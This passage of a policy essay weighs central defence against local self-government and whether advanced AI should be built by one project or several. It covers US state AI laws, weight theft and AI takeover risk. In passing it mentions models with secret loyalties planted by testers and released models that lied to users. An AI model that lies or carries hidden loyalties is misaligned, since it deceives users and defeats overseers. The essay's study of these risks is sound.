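The war also put pressure on local self-government. In late 2023 parliament moved the income tax on soldiers' pay from the hromadas to the central budget to buy weapons. This was a real loss for towns with large garrisons, though the weapons protected them too. Martial law forbids elections, so councillors elected in 2020 have stayed in office beyond their term. The president can also appoint military administrations for particular towns. He did so in Chernihiv in 2023, after Russian troops had left the region, and the administration's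 head and the elected city leaders then quarrelled over who was in charge. Such an administration is easy to justify in a town under fire, but the further a town is from the fighting, the more it looks like a way to control an independent city.

### Nozick's framework and three hard cases

The philosopher Robert Nozick tried to combine a common protector with as much local freedom as possible in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He thought that no single way of life could suit everyone, so people should be free to found communities of any kind and to join any that would accept them. A community could be religious, communist or very strict, as long as its members had chosen it and could leave. A minimal state above the communities would protect people against force, theft and fraud, enforce contracts, stop communities from attacking one another, and make sure that people could leave.

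This framework fits most of the local choices described so far. Catastrophic threats test it because a community can endanger outsiders without attacking anybody. Elsewhere in the book, Nozick argued that people may forbid an activity that is too dangerous to others if they compensate anyone the ban disadvantages. In his example, others may stop a man with epilepsy from driving, but they should help pay for other transport.

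Most communities that refuse inspection will have nothing to hide. Suppose that, out of a thousand communities, one is building a weapon and refuses inspection, and 5 per cent of the innocent ones refuse on principle. About 51 communities would then refuse, and 50 of them would be innocent. Forcing entry to all of them would catch the guilty one but seriously damage trust. The protector can often avoid this by inspecting the suppliers of dangerous materials instead. A religious commune that never orders laboratory equipment could then keep inspectors out. Watching suppliers would not help against a weapon as easy to make as Bostrom's imaginary bomb, and the protector would then have to choose between entering homes and accepting the risk.

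The members of a community that wants to do dangerous research may all agree to the risk, but their consent covers very little of it. If a community of 10,000 people releases a disease that threatens all 8 billion equally, its members bear one part in 800,000 of the danger. Nozick's principle allows the others to stop the work and compensate the researchers, for instance by paying for a safer laboratory somewhere else. The harder problem is that nobody may know how dangerous the research is until somebody does it. The same experiment might lead to a vaccine, so a ban can also harm outsiders. An independent panel could weigh the danger against the possible benefit, but somebody outside the community must have the power to forbid the research.

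**A community that wants to leave with its weapons.** When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine had about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads on its territory, though Moscow kept control of their launch codes. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give them up, and in return Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. The agreement left the world with fewer nuclear powers, but Russia broke its promise in 2014 and again in 2022. Neighbours have good reason to insist that a departing community leave such weapons behind, but the community has equally good reason to want protection afterwards that doesn't depend on a promise nobody can enforce.

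In all three cases, the protector must be able to control a few very dangerous activities, even in communities that want nothing to do with it. Nozick's communities might not expect a minimal state to have this power. In his framework, Nozick does not say who would keep the list of such activities short.

### Whether federal law should displace state AI laws

The United States is having a version of this argument about AI. California and New York require the developers of the most advanced models to publish plans for preventing catastrophes and to report serious incidents. Illinois added a requirement for independent audits. Opponents of such laws want preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject.

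In the Trump administration's *Executive Order 14365* (2025), the president complained of "50 discordant" state standards for AI. He argued that they are hard for start-ups to follow, that some reach beyond state borders, and that they could make the country lose its lead over foreign rivals. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports an estimate by the Computer & Communications Industry Association that preempting state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about 600 billion dollars through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the figure depends on the association's own assumptions. The association also counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law.

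The complaint about start-ups is fair for some of these laws. California, for example, requires developers of any size to publish summaries of their training data. The complaint is much weaker against the laws on catastrophic risk, because they apply to the few companies that can afford to train the most advanced models.

A better argument for federal rules is that states lack the capacity to regulate AI companies well. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, points out that AI companies in Illinois will choose and pay their own auditors, who may compete for business by being easy to satisfy. Illinois has no agency with explicit power to write detailed rules against this, whereas the Commerce Department has decades of experience with complex regulation. In California, Elon Musk's xAI complied with the state's law by publishing a very thin safety plan, and the state has no realistic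 way to demand a better one. Bullock also thinks only the federal government can handle the most serious security risks, and that it should start building expertise now because this takes years.

Yet Bullock opposed the draft bill he was writing about, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June. For three years, it would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating" the development of any AI model. He expected courts to read this broadly enough to strike down some child-protection laws, and feared that it would also block laws that states might pass as AI grows more dangerous. States have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws, so a weak federal law might stay in place for a long time with nothing to supplement it. Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children*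 similarly objects that the draft would leave oversight to a federal government that has repeatedly failed to provide it.

The five tasks help to separate the points in dispute. A dangerous model can harm people in every state, which is a reason for a national minimum but not for a ban on stricter state rules, since those mainly raise companies' costs. Detection needs national expertise, but state officials can also read the reports. The draft bill would have let state attorneys general receive companies' confidential reports and help enforce the rules. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) describes this as a way to keep the federal government from being "a single point of failure". Money would come from the federal government, which would raise yearly funding for its office that tests AI models from 15 million dollars to 100 million.

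The case for national control is strongest for urgent decisions, because one state's order cannot reliably stop a model that people use everywhere. Obernolte and Trahan's later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding of danger. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. No other federal official could restrict a model on these grounds. Anthropic had none of these protections when the government forced it to withdraw two models in June.

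### How the dispute stands in December 2026

No federal statute overrides the state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a ten-year ban on them from a budget bill. In December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funds from states with "onerous" ones. The central government can thus use funding to control state rules that it has not managed to change by law.

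The threat does not seem to have discouraged many states. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that legislators had introduced more AI bills than the year before, and that the Illinois audit bill had passed almost unanimously. In May, however, Colorado replaced its law against algorithmic discrimination with a milder one, after xAI and the Justice Department had sued but before any court had ruled. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes an argument by Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center that a president has no authority to cancel state laws.

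The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, covers only developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The original version would have barred states from adding their own requirements on transparency about catastrophic risks, independent audits and incident reports. On 19 November Trahan announced a revision that would make the federal rules a floor, so more protective state laws would survive. She has not yet released the full text. If the bill does not pass before the present Congress ends in early January, it must be reintroduced. Smith (2026) notes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that Democrats will then control both chambers, which improves the prospects of a floor, although the president could still veto it.

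A floor would settle the safety dispute better than the commercial one, because companies would still face different rules in different states. Somebody would also have to decide which state laws count as "more protective". For example, a law requiring companies to publish their safety tests in full would help the public check them but might also help an attacker.

### Where the conflict is real

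The table sorts examples of each task by how much central defence and local self-government conflict. A conflict is partial if payment, compensation or an agreement in advance can remove much of it.

| Task | Real conflict | Partial conflict | Only apparent conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting rules | Banning research that could start a pandemic | A large state's strict rules that companies follow everywhere | Local rules stricter than a national minimum |
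| Paying | Taking local revenue to buy weapons | Grants with conditions attached | Central money for duties that towns already perform |
| Detecting | Entering a community that refuses inspection | Reporting an outbreak that may lead to travel bans | Sharing river gauges and sewage tests |
| Deciding | An unforeseen emergency in which one community must bear the loss | A floodgate with an agreed trigger and compensation | Closing a school because of a local outbreak |
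| Acting | Command of the army and control of nuclear weapons | A military administration in a town under fire | Shelter, rescue and repairs |

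## Whether advanced AI should be built by one project or several

An AI system that can design vaccines can probably also design viruses, and whoever controls the most capable system has power over everyone without a comparable one. The same system may be the threat, the defence and the source of a tyranny, so the arguments for central control and against concentrated power support different answers to who should build it.

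Some people want a single project to build advanced AI. In 2024 a commission of the US Congress called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which quotes the commission, warns that a careless or insecure project could do more harm than having no project. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*, that the leading companies would merge under the US government because no start-up could withstand all-out espionage.

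Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar compared the alternatives in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They use "centralising" to mean merging the Western projects or closing all but the leader, so that only one organisation does pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. "Western" mostly means American, because they expect no serious contenders outside the United States and China.

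One reader replied that strict licensing of new models would already be centralisation. But a licensing office would only set rules and decide who may train a model, while a single project would also do the training, so the people running it would have the model and could use it.

### Racing and the length of a pause

Companies that race one another may neglect safety. A single project would end that race, although its own teams might still compete. But rivals also have reasons to examine each other's systems and publish safety research, and customers may prefer a safer product if they can recognise one. Davidson and Hadshar think ordinary regulation could deal with much of the remaining problem.

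No single government can regulate both the United States and China, so the race between them is harder to control. Going faster now could allow more caution later. A country with a long lead can pause at the most dangerous stage, between AI that matches people and AI that far exceeds them, and still be first. One project that pooled all the Western chips might gain such a lead. The invented figures below show how this could work or fail.

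| | US reaches the dangerous stage | China reaches it | Longest pause without losing the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several US projects | 24 months | 30 months | 6 months |
| One US project with pooled chips | 18 months | 30 months | 12 months |
| China responds by speeding up | 18 months | 24 months | 6 months |
| Bureaucracy also slows the US project | 21 months | 24 months | 3 months |

In the third row, the possible pause is no longer than at the start, and both countries arrive six months sooner, with less time to prepare. Davidson and Hadshar think China would probably speed up, because merging all American efforts would signal that the United States considered AGI decisive and meant to dominate. Stopping would also be politically hard for a project founded to beat China, however long its lead.

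Readers disagreed about whether a single project would be fast. The Manhattan Project sped up the atomic bomb, but there was hardly any Western effort before it. One reader blamed the slow progress of fusion power on funders who had bet on a single reactor design, while another blamed the materials and electronics of the time. A third said a slow project might be good because it would leave more time to make AI safe. That is true only if China doesn't overtake the project in the meantime.

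All this assumes that a lead of a few months matters a great deal. Bauschard (2026) doubts this in *The Race to What?*, asking how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy and alliances also count. In a RAND collection, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon argues that even a huge lead in AI would not let a country safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Karl Mueller replies, in effect, that leaders act on what they believe. If Beijing feared that an American project was about to make its nuclear weapons useless, it might attack first even if the fear was mistaken. A single national project seems more likely to cause that fear than several companies selling chatbots.

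### Fewer targets, but a larger prize

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the model without the cost of training it. With one project there are fewer security systems to break, and the government would probably protect it with its best people. One reader illustrated the advantage with made-up numbers. A thief might have a 50 per cent chance against a single project. Against three projects the thief has to divide the effort, so the chance against each falls to 33 per cent, but the chance of at least one success is

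1 − 0.67³ = 70 per cent

For three projects to be as safe as the single one, the chance against each would have to fall to about 21 per cent.

Another reader objected that several projects are only as secure as the weakest one. Suppose two companies each have a 10 per cent chance of having their model stolen and a third has a 60 per cent chance. The chance of at least one theft is 68 per cent. Perfect security at the two careful companies would only reduce it to 60 per cent, whereas bringing the third up to their standard would reduce it to 27 per cent. This supports a common minimum standard at least as much as a merger. The objection is also weaker if the careless company's model is a year behind the others, because its theft would matter less.

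Davidson and Hadshar accept that a single project would probably be harder to steal from, but they expect thieves to try harder and start sooner. The project might also employ more people than the companies it replaced, and so have more potential spies. In their example, three laboratories with 100 staff each become a national project with 1,000. They think the US government could protect between two and five projects to a high standard.

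In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI employee. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026) notes that prosecutors have not charged him with foreign espionage. The government has not said whether he acted alone. If the accusation is true, it shows that an insider can get past a leading company's defences, and a merged project would also have insiders.

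Better security would also deter criminals and small states more than it would deter China. China has the most skill at stealing models, and an American national project would give it a stronger motive to do so. Centralising is therefore more likely to keep dangerous models from terrorists than from the Chinese government.

### Lost rivals, poorer access and one government

A single project would have no Western competitor with the skill and motive to expose its misconduct. This matters especially for the secret loyalties that could help a small group seize power, because few outsiders could find them.

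The public would probably get worse AI as well. A company with rivals has to sell good models soon and fairly cheaply, or customers go elsewhere. A monopoly could sell an older model at a high price and keep the best for itself. One reader thought this trivial, since people can wait a few years. Davidson and Hadshar answered that they were worried about a few people having enormously more power than everyone else during those years.

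A single project would also be closer to the government, because a president has limited time and attention and could work much more closely with one project than with six. The government and the project would then be less able to check each other. A secret project might also make the public lose trust in AI. An article in Lawfare compares AI to nuclear power, which lost much of its support partly because people associated it with weapons.

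Good design could reduce these dangers. The project could do only the pre-training and safety tests, and let many private companies adapt the model and sell it. The law could forbid it to lobby, advertise or buy newspapers. Davidson and Hadshar like such ideas but doubt they would last. A monopoly has no rivals to lose customers to, so it can ignore its charter without penalty unless somebody can still enforce it.

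### The One Ring

The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt has compared a single successful AGI project to the One Ring in *The Lord of the Rings*, which gives its owner the power to dominate everyone else and corrupts even those who mean well. He fears that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all its rivals combined.

Cotton-Barratt attributes the corruption to the loss of ordinary social pressure. Most people behave fairly well because they live among others of roughly equal power, whose help they need and whose anger they have to fear. A person or organisation that no longer depends on anybody escapes that pressure. A project that might reach that position would also attract people who want power. Even if its rulers stayed kind, he thinks something would be wrong, just as it is wrong to own a slave even if you treat him well.

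He calls the essay deliberately one-sided and allows that a single project may be inevitable, or the best choice available. He would have more trust in people who chose it fully aware of what was bad about it. He also thinks several projects would remove much of the danger, unless they colluded.

But his argument is about the size of a lead, and a lead can arise without a merger. One of five companies could pull far ahead of the other four. A slow national project with China close behind, on the other hand, might not dominate anyone. Davidson and Hadshar mention this last possibility but give it little weight.

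### A tentative verdict and a dispute about apples

Davidson and Hadshar conclude that centralising is probably harmful because of the risk from concentrated power. They are much more confident that the question is open, and they caution readers against feeling sure that centralising would be good. They also think the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement is larger than the difference between one project and several. One of them later commented below the essay that two projects were probably better than one, and also better than six.

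Their conclusion depends on how they rank the risks. They put the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10 per cent, which is lower than many other researchers' estimates, and admit that they have not modelled the trade-off. If an AI takes control from everyone, it matters little how many people shared control beforehand. Several readers thought that an AI takeover, or the spread of weapons that could end civilisation, might easily outweigh the danger of concentrated power.

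One of these readers applied Bostrom's urn to AI. Each attempt to build AGI is a draw, and some of the balls are systems that turn against people. On this view, one such system is enough to ruin the outcome for everyone. If each project has a 5 per cent chance of drawing such a system, five independent projects have a 23 per cent chance of drawing at least one.

Supporters of several projects argued that a single careful company could discover how to make AI reliably safe, or prove that the usual training methods are dangerous, and that everyone could then use the result. If each of five projects independently has a 20 per cent chance of such a discovery, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 67 per cent.

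These are two of the patterns that Hirshleifer described. There should be few projects if the worst one determines everyone's safety, and more if the best one does. The answer may change over time, since the authors' side expects the best project to matter more at first and the worst to matter more once AI can design weapons that could end the world. The reader doubted that companies would give valuable discoveries to their competitors, and later added that companies had released models that lied to users and that people, including the reader, had kept using them. The authors' side agreed that this was discouraging, but did not expect a typical government project to do much better.

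### Three risks in invented figures

A simple model, in which all the numbers are invented, shows where the disagreement lies. Suppose that at most one of the three catastrophes can happen, so their probabilities can be added, and that both arrangements have the same effect on China.

The two arrangements differ in how they can go wrong. With one project, outside checks on its leaders may fail. If the checks hold, the chance that a small group seizes power permanently is 3 per cent, the same as with several projects. If they fail, it is 15 per cent. With several projects, the weakest may fall below the safety and security standards that a single project would meet. If it does, the chance of an AI takeover rises from 6 to 10 per cent, and the chance of a catastrophe with a stolen model rises from 3 to 7. If each failure is as likely as not, the result is:

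| Catastrophe | One project | Several projects |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 6% | 8% |
| Misuse of a stolen model | 3% | 5% |
| Permanent seizure of power | 9% | 3% |
| Total | 18% | 16% |

Several projects come out slightly safer, but modest changes to either of the two failure rates reverse the order.

| Chance that checks on one project fail | Chance that the weakest of several falls short | Total with one | Total with several |
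|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 18% | 16% |
| 25% | 50% | 15% | 16% |
| 50% | 90% | 18% | 19.2% |
| 25% | 25% | 15% | 14% |

With these numbers, one project is safer only if its checks are less than two thirds as likely to fail as the weakest company is to fall short. Davidson and Hadshar point out that the two chances probably rise and fall together, because both depend on a competent government. Officials who could run one project safely could probably also regulate several. If the two chances are equal, several projects are safer, but only because a company's failure does less harm in this model than a failure of the checks.

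Failed checks add 12 percentage points of risk, and a careless company adds 8. Counting a dictatorship as only half as bad as the other two catastrophes would also reverse the first result, to 13.5 against 14.5.

Evidence could replace some of the guesses about both options. The checks on a single project look stronger if courts and legislators have reversed government decisions about AI, if auditors can find loyalties that testers have hidden in a model, and if the law guarantees those auditors access. For several projects, the useful evidence comes from the least careful company rather than from industry averages. It includes how well that company protects its model when friendly experts try to steal it, and whether it delays a profitable release after evaluators object.

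### The argument two years later

Davidson and Hadshar denied that a merger was inevitable, and so far they have been right. In December 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have models near the frontier, and other American companies are trying to catch up. Some people still propose public ownership in other forms. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) want models that serve democratic values instead of profits.

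The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and only some months behind the leading American models. This weakens the argument that AI should be built by one project to prevent theft. If a similar model will soon be freely available, securing the leading one gives only months of protection. Those months can still be valuable if defenders use them to repair software or prepare vaccines. The short gap also limits how long the United States could pause development without losing its lead.

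Competition has had mixed results in making AI companies safer. In June, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, compared AI development to a car with no brake pedal (Quartz, 2026). In September, his colleague Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic had always tried to start a race to the top on safety, but that the industry now also had to slow down. Leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Amodei accepted that the American lead over China limits how far companies can slow down, the same reasoning that Davidson and Hadshar use in their comparison.

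AI companies have taken a few practical steps beyond agreeing in principle. Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators offices, badges and laptops, and OpenAI said it would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Kitson's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks. A lawsuit then claimed that the companies' slowdown broke competition law and may have harmed paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Davidson and Hadshar had counted competition law as a barrier to a single project, but it may also deter several projects from making the agreements that would keep them safe.

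They also expected the government to become heavily involved without merging the companies, and it has. Since forcing Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, it has influenced releases case by case and without clear rules, according to Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy*. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that the limits could slow American companies and help Chinese ones. They also affect the balance of power, because the companies are now less independent than their number suggests. Rivals can still expose one another's faults, but if the same officials can hold back any company's model, each company has a reason to stay on good terms with them. The country could end up with much of the political danger of a single project but without its tighter security.

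The claim that a single project is not inevitable is hardest to defend if AI takes over AI research. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, quote Clark as now thinking it more likely that AI will be able to improve itself without human help in 2027. The first company to reach that point might pull so far ahead that there was effectively only one project, even though nobody had chosen that outcome. Davidson and Hadshar suggest forcing such a leader to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, and to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the computing power. Those measures would keep rivals in business, but they would also spread dangerous abilities, as Buterin's mandates would.

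## Whether a reformed central order could avoid both dangers

People looked for a political order that would protect them from both conquest and tyranny long before anyone worried about AI. Montesquieu, in *Concerning The Laws in The Relation They Have with Defensive Strength*, the ninth book of *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), wrote that a foreign army destroys a small republic and internal corruption destroys a large one. He thought everyone would have had to accept the rule of one man if people had not invented the federal republic, in which several small states keep their own governments and together form a larger state for defence.

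Montesquieu explained why nobody could easily seize such a union. An ambitious man is unlikely to be equally popular in every member state. If he grows too strong in one, the others will be alarmed. If he conquers some of them, the rest can use forces he does not control to defeat him before he secures his power.

This works only if no member is stronger than all the others combined. In a union of ten equal states, a man who seizes one faces the other nine. In the German Empire of 1871, Prussia alone had about three fifths of the population, and whoever ruled Prussia largely ruled Germany. Wolfe (1977), in *The Confederate Republic in Montesquieu*, leaned towards thinking such a republic impracticable.

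In *Federalist 9*, Hamilton quoted Montesquieu at length because the Anti-Federalists liked to cite Montesquieu's preference for small republics. But Hamilton stretched Montesquieu's idea of a confederacy. He wrote that a union would still be one even if its members were "in perfect subordination to the general authority", as long as they had to exist for local purposes. Such subordinate members might have no forces of their own, and a usurper would then have much less to fear from them.

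### Deudney's third form of order

Deudney built a general theory of security on this tradition. As Inoguchi explains in a review of *Bounding Power* (2008), the theory holds that people are safe when something restrains violence. Sometimes a mountain range or a lack of advanced weapons provides that restraint. Otherwise, people have to construct the restraints themselves.

Anarchy fails because nothing stops the parties from attacking one another. Hierarchy also fails, because it puts one authority in command of the rest and nothing restrains that authority. Locke thought people were worse off under the arbitrary power of one man who commands 100,000 others than under the arbitrary power of 100,000 separate men. Deudney's third form is negarchy, in which the parties can stop one another from using force but none can command the rest.

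His main example, in *The Philadelphian system* (Deudney, 1995), is the American union between 1787 and 1861. The centre had no monopoly of legitimate force, so the union was not a state in the usual sense, but its members had too little autonomy to count as independent countries. Congress could raise an army and a navy. The states kept their own militias and appointed the officers, and Congress could call the militias out only to enforce federal law, put down insurrections or repel invasions. Authority was also divided, since every state had its own courts and an equal vote in the Senate.

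In *Federalist, no. 46*, Madison estimated that no country could support a standing army larger than 1 per cent of its population, which in the United States came to 25,000 or 30,000 men. If a tyrant used such an army, nearly half a million armed citizens would oppose it, outnumbering the soldiers by roughly 17 or 20 to one.

The arrangement passed a serious test in 1832, when South Carolina declared a federal tariff void and began raising troops. President Andrew Jackson threatened to use force. Congress then lowered the tariff, and the state backed down. Each side could have hurt the other badly, which gave both a reason to bargain.

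### Civil war and the growth of the centre

The union's largest quarrel was over slavery. For decades Congress tried to admit slave states and free states in pairs, so that neither side could outvote the other in the Senate. Then two free states joined in a row, Minnesota in 1858 and Oregon in 1859. Deudney notes that the South's position began to look hopeless unless it could expand into the Caribbean. Eleven states left after Lincoln won the election of 1860, and at least 620,000 soldiers died in the civil war that followed. The regular army had about 16,000 men when the war began, and state militias supplied many of the first regiments on both sides.

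The division of arms that was supposed to prevent tyranny thus also made it easier to start a civil war. A balance between states can fail inside a union much as it fails between countries. A reviewer on the site *The Long View* concludes that the early union differed only in degree from Europe after the Napoleonic Wars, whereas Deudney thinks it was fundamentally different. The Civil War supports the reviewer's view, although the seven decades without war between the states are some evidence for Deudney's.

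The union also did nothing for people whom the states oppressed. In 1860 nearly four million Americans were slaves. John C. Calhoun, a South Carolina senator, argued that it is "the negative power which makes the constitution", meaning the power to block action. He wanted that power to protect slavery. Governments can restrain one another and still tyrannize their own people. Ending slavery required the central government to win the Civil War.

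The centre has grown enormously since then. In *The Constitution, Federal Power, and the Military* (2026), Watkins argues that this growth has turned nearly every issue into a national conflict, raised the stakes of political disagreement and deepened division. Military force explains little of the growth. Madison expected that Americans would not tolerate a large permanent army, and according to a commentary on *Federalist No. 46*, he was right for about a century and a half. The centre gained more leverage from money. Southern states formally stopped resisting school desegregation after the Civil Rights Act of 1964 cut off federal education funds to segregated schools. That was a good result, but Washington can use the same method for worse purposes, and the militias Madison counted on offer no protection against it.

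Deudney traces the growth of presidential power to America's increasingly intense competition with the rest of the world. If he is right, a union of the whole world would escape that pressure because it would have no foreign rivals. Caplan feared that it would also have no outsiders who could bring it down.

Deudney argues in *Bounding Power* (2010) that modern weapons have made some mutually restraining form of world government necessary for security. Marquis and Coyne, in *The Philadelphian System and International Federalism*, reject the idea that the American system could work internationally. There are good reasons to doubt that it could, because the American states shared a language and English political institutions, and an ocean separated them from the great powers. Inoguchi asks how countries could form a world government without the violence and hierarchy that Deudney's theory is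 supposed to avoid. An American plan to control nuclear weapons met this difficulty in 1946.

### A mandate limited to named dangers

Early that year a State Department committee under Dean Acheson studied how to control atomic energy. David Lilienthal chaired its board of consultants, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer shaped much of their report. The consultants rejected a ban that relied on inspectors alone, because if countries could mine and enrich uranium for peaceful purposes, inspectors would have to discover whether each plant also had a secret military use.

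The Acheson-Lilienthal plan instead gave an international Atomic Development Authority sole control of uranium mines and of every later step that could lead to a bomb. Any uranium mine or enrichment plant under national control would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose. Countries could do safer work, such as medical research, under licence.

A mandate like this makes abuse easier to recognise, because an authority that runs uranium mines has no excuse for reading people's letters. It also answers part of the question that Nozick's framework left open, since the charter keeps the list of forbidden activities short. However, the authority would own everything needed to make bombs. The plan therefore spread its plants among several countries, so that a government that seized the plants on its territory would alarm the others before it had a weapon, much as Montesquieu's usurper alarms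 the neighbouring states.

Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946, with punishments that no great power could veto. The United States would have kept its bombs until the system was working, but the Soviet Union wanted the Americans to give them up first. Neither would accept being weaker during the transition, and the negotiations failed. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

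A narrow mandate works for uranium because uranium is hard to enrich and easy to define. Large AI chips are the nearest equivalent, but better methods keep reducing the number of chips that a given capability requires. An authority over the largest data centres would therefore have to extend its mandate to smaller ones every few years or become useless.

### Emergencies that end by default

Extra powers are less dangerous if they expire by default. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a strict form of this in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). After a major terrorist attack, the government could act alone for a week or two. The emergency would then lapse unless a majority of the legislature extended it for about two months. The next extension would need 60 per cent, the one after that 70, and every later one 80.

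In a chamber of 100 members, 50 opponents could end the emergency at the first vote, 41 at the second, 31 at the third and 21 at the fourth. South Africa's constitution has a milder version, which requires a 60 per cent vote for every extension after the first.

American law puts the burden on those who want to end an emergency. A president can renew a national emergency each year without Congress's approval, and Congress can end it only by a resolution that the president may veto. In 2019 both houses voted to end an emergency that Donald Trump had declared at the Mexican border. He vetoed the resolution, and the House vote to override him, 248 to 181, fell well short of the two thirds required. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in 1979, and presidents have renewed it for more than four decades.

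Ackerman's scheme would quickly end powers granted for a pretended emergency, but it might also end them during a real one. A pandemic can last two years, and a party with just over a fifth of the seats could demand favours in return for its votes. A legislature could reduce this danger by passing ordinary laws for problems that turn out to be permanent. The scheme also fails against a ruler whose party holds four fifths of the seats, or who arrests enough of his opponents. The evidence on natural disasters suggests that narrower emergency powers need not lead to more deaths, but it does not cover rules of this kind.

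### Five keyholders

Another device requires several people to approve an action. Suppose five people each hold a key to some dangerous power, and any three of them can use it. When there is a good reason to act, each is available and willing 90 per cent of the time. When somebody wants to abuse the power, each has a 10 per cent chance of going along. If all five act independently, the chance that at least three are there for a rightful action is

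10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ = 99.1 per cent

The chance that at least three join a wrongful one is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.9 per cent

The group is both more reliable and harder to corrupt than a single keyholder, for whom the corresponding figures would be 90 per cent and 10 per cent. The table gives the results for other rules.

| Keys needed | Rightful action succeeds | Wrongful action succeeds |
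|---|---|---|
| One, with a single keyholder | 90% | 10% |
| Any one of five | 99.999% | 41% |
| Any two of five | 99.95% | 8.1% |
| Any three of five | 99.1% | 0.9% |
| Any four of five | 91.9% | 0.05% |
| All five | 59% | 0.001% |

Shared loyalties can destroy the gain. If two of the five always follow the same party leader, who has a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt, the chance of a wrongful action under the three-key rule triples to 2.8 per cent. If three follow that leader, the chance is 10 per cent, the same as if the leader held the only key.

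Keyholders may also share a loyalty that is not political. If they all ask the same AI system for advice, they may all make the same mistake, or all obey whoever has tampered with it. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, propose treating some AI systems as centres of power in their own right, alongside people, states and companies, with checks among all four. Whether or not one accepts that label, the proposal is a useful reminder that keyholders' independence depends partly on who or what advises them.

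A weapon that needs several keys should not fire if one is missing. Under Buterin's emergency brake, however, a missing signature stops the world's large AI chips, so any one of the three bodies that must sign can stop them by refusing. If each body has an independent 10 per cent chance of abusing this power, the chance that at least one does is about 27 per cent.

For example, at least three of seven trusted volunteers must normally attend before anyone can use the master key that protects part of the internet's address system. In April 2020 the pandemic kept them from travelling, so several posted their own keys to staff, who acted for them while they watched by video. Nothing went wrong, but the emergency had temporarily given one organisation control of the keys.

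### Forces that no one commander controls

Unlike keys, separate armed forces can restrain people who don't follow the procedure, and Madison expected the militias to do this. Hamilton disagreed in number 25 of *The Federalist Papers*. He thought people would usually side with their own state against the union, and that giving the states independent armies as well would tempt them to overthrow it. He also thought an army was safer in the hands of the government that people distrusted more. The events of 1861 bear out his first worry, but they do not show that a national army is safe.

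A separate force is also useless if its commanders won't use it. In July 1932 the German chancellor, Franz von Papen, removed the government of Prussia by emergency decree. Prussia had the largest police force in Germany, but its ministers went to court instead of ordering the police to resist. Six months later Hitler became chancellor, and Hermann Göring took charge of that police force.

Madison's numbers no longer hold in the United States. It has about 1.3 million full-time military personnel and about 430,000 in the state-based National Guard, which the president can call into federal service. Automated weapons could completely remove the limit he relied on, since an army of machines does not have to recruit 1 per cent of the population.

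### Outside audit and inspection that keeps secrets

Auditors can discover whether a central authority, or a company under it, is keeping to its limits, but how truthfully they report depends greatly on who pays them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), found that these auditors reported 7 per cent of factories as breaking the limit on airborne particles, when 59 per cent did. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked a sample of their readings. The auditors became about 80 per cent less likely to pass a factory that broke the limit, and those factories polluted less.

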